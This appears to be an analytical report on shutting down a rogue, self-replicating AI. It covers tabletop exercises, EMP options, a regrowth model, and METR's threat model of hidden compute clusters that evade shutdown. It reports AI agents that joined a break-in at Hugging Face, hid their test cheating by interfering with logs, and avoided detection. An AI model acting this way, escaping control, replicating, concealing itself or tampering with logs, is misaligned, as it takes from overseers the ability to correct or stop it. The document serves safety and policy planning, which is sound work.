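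Participants saw these responses as incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help with an AI. If the government blamed the wrong attacker, it could therefore lose the foreign cooperation it needed to reach copies of the AI abroad. Participants wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly and a private channel to China set up before any crisis.

They also looked for "no-regret" measures, which a government could take before identifying the attacker because they would make sense whoever was responsible. These included isolating data centers that might be compromised, strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and the military, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A national power cut would be a much worse choice while the attacker was still unknown, because it would do little to stop human hackers working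 from another country.

All four groups wanted to shut down infected or especially vulnerable systems, but doubted the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also asked how much their emergency measures would harm the economy and society. Some suggested building physical off switches into machines, since the AI might already control the software.

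In the second half, every group wanted to attack the AI but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so responders would need another way to talk to companies and allies. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, but others feared they would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

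The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want than of what would work. RAND wrote the scenario so that the AI had already spread around the world by the second half, which made an effective targeted shutdown very unlikely. Four short sessions also can't show how real officials would behave over several days of a crisis. But experienced participants repeatedly asked for a precise way to shut systems down and found they didn't have one, which suggests that a government might resort to a blanket shutdown because nobody had prepared anything narrower.

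### Electromagnetic pulse

The most extreme blanket measure would be to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground so that their electromagnetic pulses damaged electronics and power lines over a wide area. Vermeer, who co-wrote RAND's report on the exercise, estimates that covering the contiguous United States at more than 75% of the pulse's peak strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, since each would reach that level over only about 100,000 square kilometers. The atmosphere would also need time to recover between detonations. Even then, he doubts that the pulses would reliably destroy the AI's hardware. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large computing facilities may be similarly shielded. Nobody can find out how much damage the pulses would do without setting one off. The attack might cripple the power and communications that people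 needed to fight the AI, while the AI recovered from backups. If the United States used the weapons over other countries, their governments could mistake the attack for a nuclear first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that electromagnetic pulse may not be a viable option, and that cutting the power to a group of data centers or a region would probably be better where officials can identify specific targets.

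## How much is a shutdown that leaks still worth?

A shutdown that leaves some copies running can still be worth a lot, because the AI can do less afterward and needs time to regain the hardware it lost. The shutdown fails only if the surviving copies can grow back quickly or do serious harm while they are few, which is possible but doesn't follow from their survival alone.

### What a large cut changes

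Suppose a rogue AI is running on 1,000 eight-chip servers and a shutdown stops 990 of them. A day's worth of bulk work, such as sending scam e-mails, now takes 100 days, though a task for a single copy takes no longer than before. The ten remaining servers also have to do all the AI's other work, including searching for new machines. If that search takes half their time, the AI has 0.5% of its old capacity left for everything else.

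A partial shutdown also weakens coordination, because fewer copies make fewer discoveries to share. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports testimony by METR's president, Chris Painter, that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in the test. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the Hugging Face break-in. If only 100 agents had been running and the same share had joined in, seven would have taken part. Seven might have been enough, since nobody has shown how many the break-in needed, but they would have had far fewer findings to build on.

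Regaining hardware is also risky for the AI. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* argues that an escaped AI has to hide, improve itself and gather resources, and that these tasks conflict. An AI running quietly on ten servers might go unnoticed for years. To get back to 1,000, it would have to rent, buy or break into 990 more while investigators were looking for such attempts. They might still miss some. Painter testified that OpenAI's agents spent days trying to hide their cheating on the tests, partly by interfering with logs.

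### How long the AI takes to grow back

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much time a shutdown buys. If a fraction *f* of the AI's capacity survives and doubles every *d* days, the AI has *f* × 2^(*t*/*d*) of its old capacity after *t* days. It is back to its old level when this equals 1, which gives:

recovery time = *d* × log₂(1/*f*)

The logarithm is the number of doublings the AI needs.

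| Capacity left | Doublings needed | Recovery if capacity doubles every 30 days | Recovery if it doubles every 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 30 days | 60 days |
| 30% | 1.7 | 52 days | 104 days |
| 20% | 2.3 | 70 days | 139 days |
| 10% | 3.3 | 100 days | 199 days |
| 1% | 6.6 | 199 days | 399 days |

If the AI was already growing at this rate before the shutdown, the same figures show how long the shutdown would delay its growth. An AI cut to 30% would reach every later size 52 days later than without the shutdown. That is more than four times as long as OpenAI took to link its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in, so even a fairly leaky shutdown could give investigators useful time.

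The doubling times are assumptions, because nobody has measured how fast a hunted AI could regain hardware. Copying alone could be much faster, and at the best-case rate of one doubling every 22 hours, the AI would recover from a 99% cut in about six days. But each new copy also needs a machine to run on, and finding machines would probably take longer than sending files.

Slowing the regrowth can be worth as much as a deeper cut. With 30% left and a 60-day doubling time, recovery takes 104 days, slightly longer than with 10% left and a 30-day doubling time. In an online debate about self-replicating AI agents, Gedeon suggests that identity checks at every computing provider would be feasible and would greatly slow such an agent's first steps. They would also do much less damage than a blackout. In the earlier example of an AI with 10,000 units of compute, a perfect targeted shutdown left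 30% running and a long blackout left 20%, so with a 30-day doubling time the blackout would delay recovery by only about 18 more days.

### Why the last few percent matter most

Each halving of the AI's surviving capacity delays it by the same amount of time. With a 30-day doubling time, cutting capacity from 100% to 50% adds 30 days, and so does cutting it from 2% to 1%, although the second cut removes one-fiftieth as much hardware. Removing the first 70% of capacity adds 52 days, and removing the next 29% adds another 147.

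The last few percent are also likely to be the hardest to find. A government might switch off most of the AI's capacity with a few phone calls to cloud companies and then spend months looking for the rest.

With only a few sites left, the AI might also die out, which the formula leaves out because it treats capacity as a smooth quantity. Suppose each site is twice as likely to set up another site as investigators are to shut it down first, and the same is true of every new site. An AI that starts from one site then has a 50% chance of eventually losing them all. If it starts from ten independent sites, the chance is only about 0.1%, since all ten would have to fail, along with every site they had set up. Getting from ten sites down to one could therefore make a huge difference. (A dormant copy could still bring the AI back later.)

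### When the model fails

The AI stops growing when it runs out of machines it can get. If the hardware it can reach provides only 5% of its old capacity, it will never return to its old level. Such a limit is more likely for a model that needs 64 of the latest chips than for one that fits on a gaming card. Gedeon thinks one crux of the debate is whether a self-replicating agent levels off or keeps growing exponentially in its abilities and ambitions, and can imagine many scenarios in which it stagnates.

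Investigators can also slow regrowth, or even reverse it, by continuing to remove the AI's machines. If the AI doubles every 30 days but investigators remove half of its machines over the same period, it stays the same size. If they remove a quarter, it grows by half every 30 days, and recovery from 1% takes about 341 days instead of 199. If they remove more than half, it shrinks. The authorities need to keep finding machines faster than the AI replaces them, but they don't have to find every machine at once. Even this may be hard, since national cleanup centers made no visible difference to how fast the Conficker botnet declined.

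Hidden stockpiles of idle machines make recovery faster. An AI might have 1% of its old capacity running and control idle machines worth another 9%. It could start those as soon as they had loaded the weights, and recovery would then take 100 days rather than 199. Investigators who measured only the running copies would think they had about twice as much time as they did.

The time until the AI becomes dangerous may matter more than the time until it regains its old capacity. If it becomes dangerous at a fraction *D* of that capacity, a shutdown that leaves a fraction *f* delays the danger by *d* × log₂(*D*/*f*), where *d* is the doubling time. If *f* is larger than *D*, there is no delay. Suppose the AI needs 10% of its old capacity to carry out a major attack and doubles its capacity every 30 days. A shutdown that leaves 1% delays the attack by about 100 days, and one that leaves 30% does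 not delay it. If the AI needs only 0.5%, even the shutdown that leaves 1% causes no delay.

### METR's analysis of rogue replication

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes published for METR in November 2024, was the first detailed analysis of how a scattered AI might survive and grow. In their scenario, a model's weights get out through theft, public release or the AI's own actions. The AI agents then earn money, use it to get more hardware, and avoid shutdown long enough to become numerous.

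Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier to this. They estimated that agents with 5% of the market for one common kind of e-mail fraud would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They also estimated that gaming GPUs made up about 10% of the hardware then available for inference, so the agents would not depend entirely on large data centers.

Their case that the agents would be hard to shut down rests on small, hidden clusters of computers. After speaking to experts, they concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of these clusters. A model can run on so few chips that a cluster need not stand out by its size or power use. If the clusters were also independent, finding one would not lead investigators to the others. Human criminal and insurgent networks organized in separate cells have often survived long campaigns against them.

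However, a small population can hide more easily than a large one, and the three disagreed about whether rogue agents would ever reach a dangerous scale. The value of a shutdown depends heavily on whether they would. If scattered agents tend to stay few and weak, a shutdown that removes 95% of an AI may have dealt with most of the problem. If they tend to grow until they are dangerous, the shutdown has only delayed the danger.

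### What METR and others have concluded since

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) later assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment" inside AI companies, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them.

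METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. But according to its *Progress Report* (2026), they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. The agents could finish some software projects that would take experts weeks, but they were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent. An AI trying to regrow while people hunted it would need all three skills.

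The Hugging Face break-in a few months later fits this picture fairly well. OpenAI was slow to recognize that its agents were responsible, but once it began stopping the tests, it shut down nearly everything within days.

These findings are only partly reassuring. They cover agents built on models from early 2026 and running on a company's own machines, which the company can search and switch off. METR expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. Companies could also have details removed from the report or withdraw from the exercise without public notice, though METR stands by its conclusions.

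Opinions differ more about agents that have already escaped. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that once an agent leaves its original machines and starts copying itself, "there is no single off switch". Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, the group behind the paper, has said that the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, values the research but compares many of its test environments to "soft jelly". Real networks would probably be harder to break into and better monitored, which would lengthen the doubling time in the regrowth model.

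*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that if agents an organization thinks it has retired keep copying themselves across many other organizations' systems, no single party has the authority to shut them all down. This slows active pursuit, even when every owner is willing to help.

### Would a small remnant be dangerous?

People who doubt that scattered agents pose a great threat point to how much more compute everyone else has. An AI on 1,000 eight-chip servers would have 8,000 chips, about 0.5% of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. A shutdown that removed 99% of them would leave it with 80. AI companies would keep building better models, and defenders could use those models to fix security flaws and search for the surviving copies. To keep up, the surviving AI would have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models with a tiny fraction of the hardware, and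 without attracting attention.

The AI would also struggle to make money legally. Competition from legitimate companies selling AI services should push the price of its work down toward the cost of the compute, so after paying for its chips it would have little left to buy more. Crime could pay better, but it would give the police a reason to look for the AI and a trail of payments to follow. On this view, misaligned AIs that companies deliberately give important work to are a bigger worry than AIs that rent servers for themselves.

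The opposing view is that a capable enough AI needs very little compute. It doesn't have to match the best models at everything if it is good at breaking into computers, copying itself and hiding. It might also persuade people to help it, or need only one successful attack. Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous, self-replicating system could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down.

An exercise in Washington, D.C., illustrates this worry. The players, who included AI experts and current or former officials, worked through a scenario based on *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, from AI researcher David Krueger's newsletter, reports that after an AI went conspicuously rogue, the players unplugged all the servers internationally, which took a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely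 agreed that it would probably find a way to outmaneuver everyone else.

The players judged that they had lost, but this was an opinion about a fictional superintelligence, and nobody played out the years that followed. The exercise is more useful for showing that unplugging everything was a mistake, because it also switched off the AIs that might have competed with the rogue one.

A shutdown should be judged partly by how it changes the balance of computing power between the defenders and the rogue AI. Suppose the defenders have a million chips and the AI has 10,000, a ratio of 100 to 1. A targeted shutdown that leaves the AI with 30% of its chips and the defenders with 90% of theirs raises the ratio to 300 to 1. A blackout that leaves each side with 20% keeps the ratio at 100 to 1, even though it stops more of the AI's chips. Unplugging every known server would leave the defenders with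 no chips, while the AI would keep any it had hidden.

More chips help only if the defenders' AIs can make good use of them. The newsletter discusses alignment researcher Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", the idea that well-aligned AIs could compete for control as effectively as rogue ones. If so, the side with more resources should usually win. But people might allow their own AIs to follow only simple, predictable orders, while the rogue AI acted freely and much faster. Removing those limits might help the defenders win, but it would also give a lot of power to other AI systems.

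For an AI about as capable as those METR tested in early 2026, the doubters seem to have the better argument. A 99% cut would leave it weak, short of money and not very good at hiding. Their argument gets weaker as models improve, because each chip can then do more harm. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model now takes 100 times the compute the survivors have, they could train an equally capable one in about four years at the slowest rate, or a little over one year at the fastest. Defenders would benefit from the same progress and have far more hardware to use it on, unless that hardware was still switched off.
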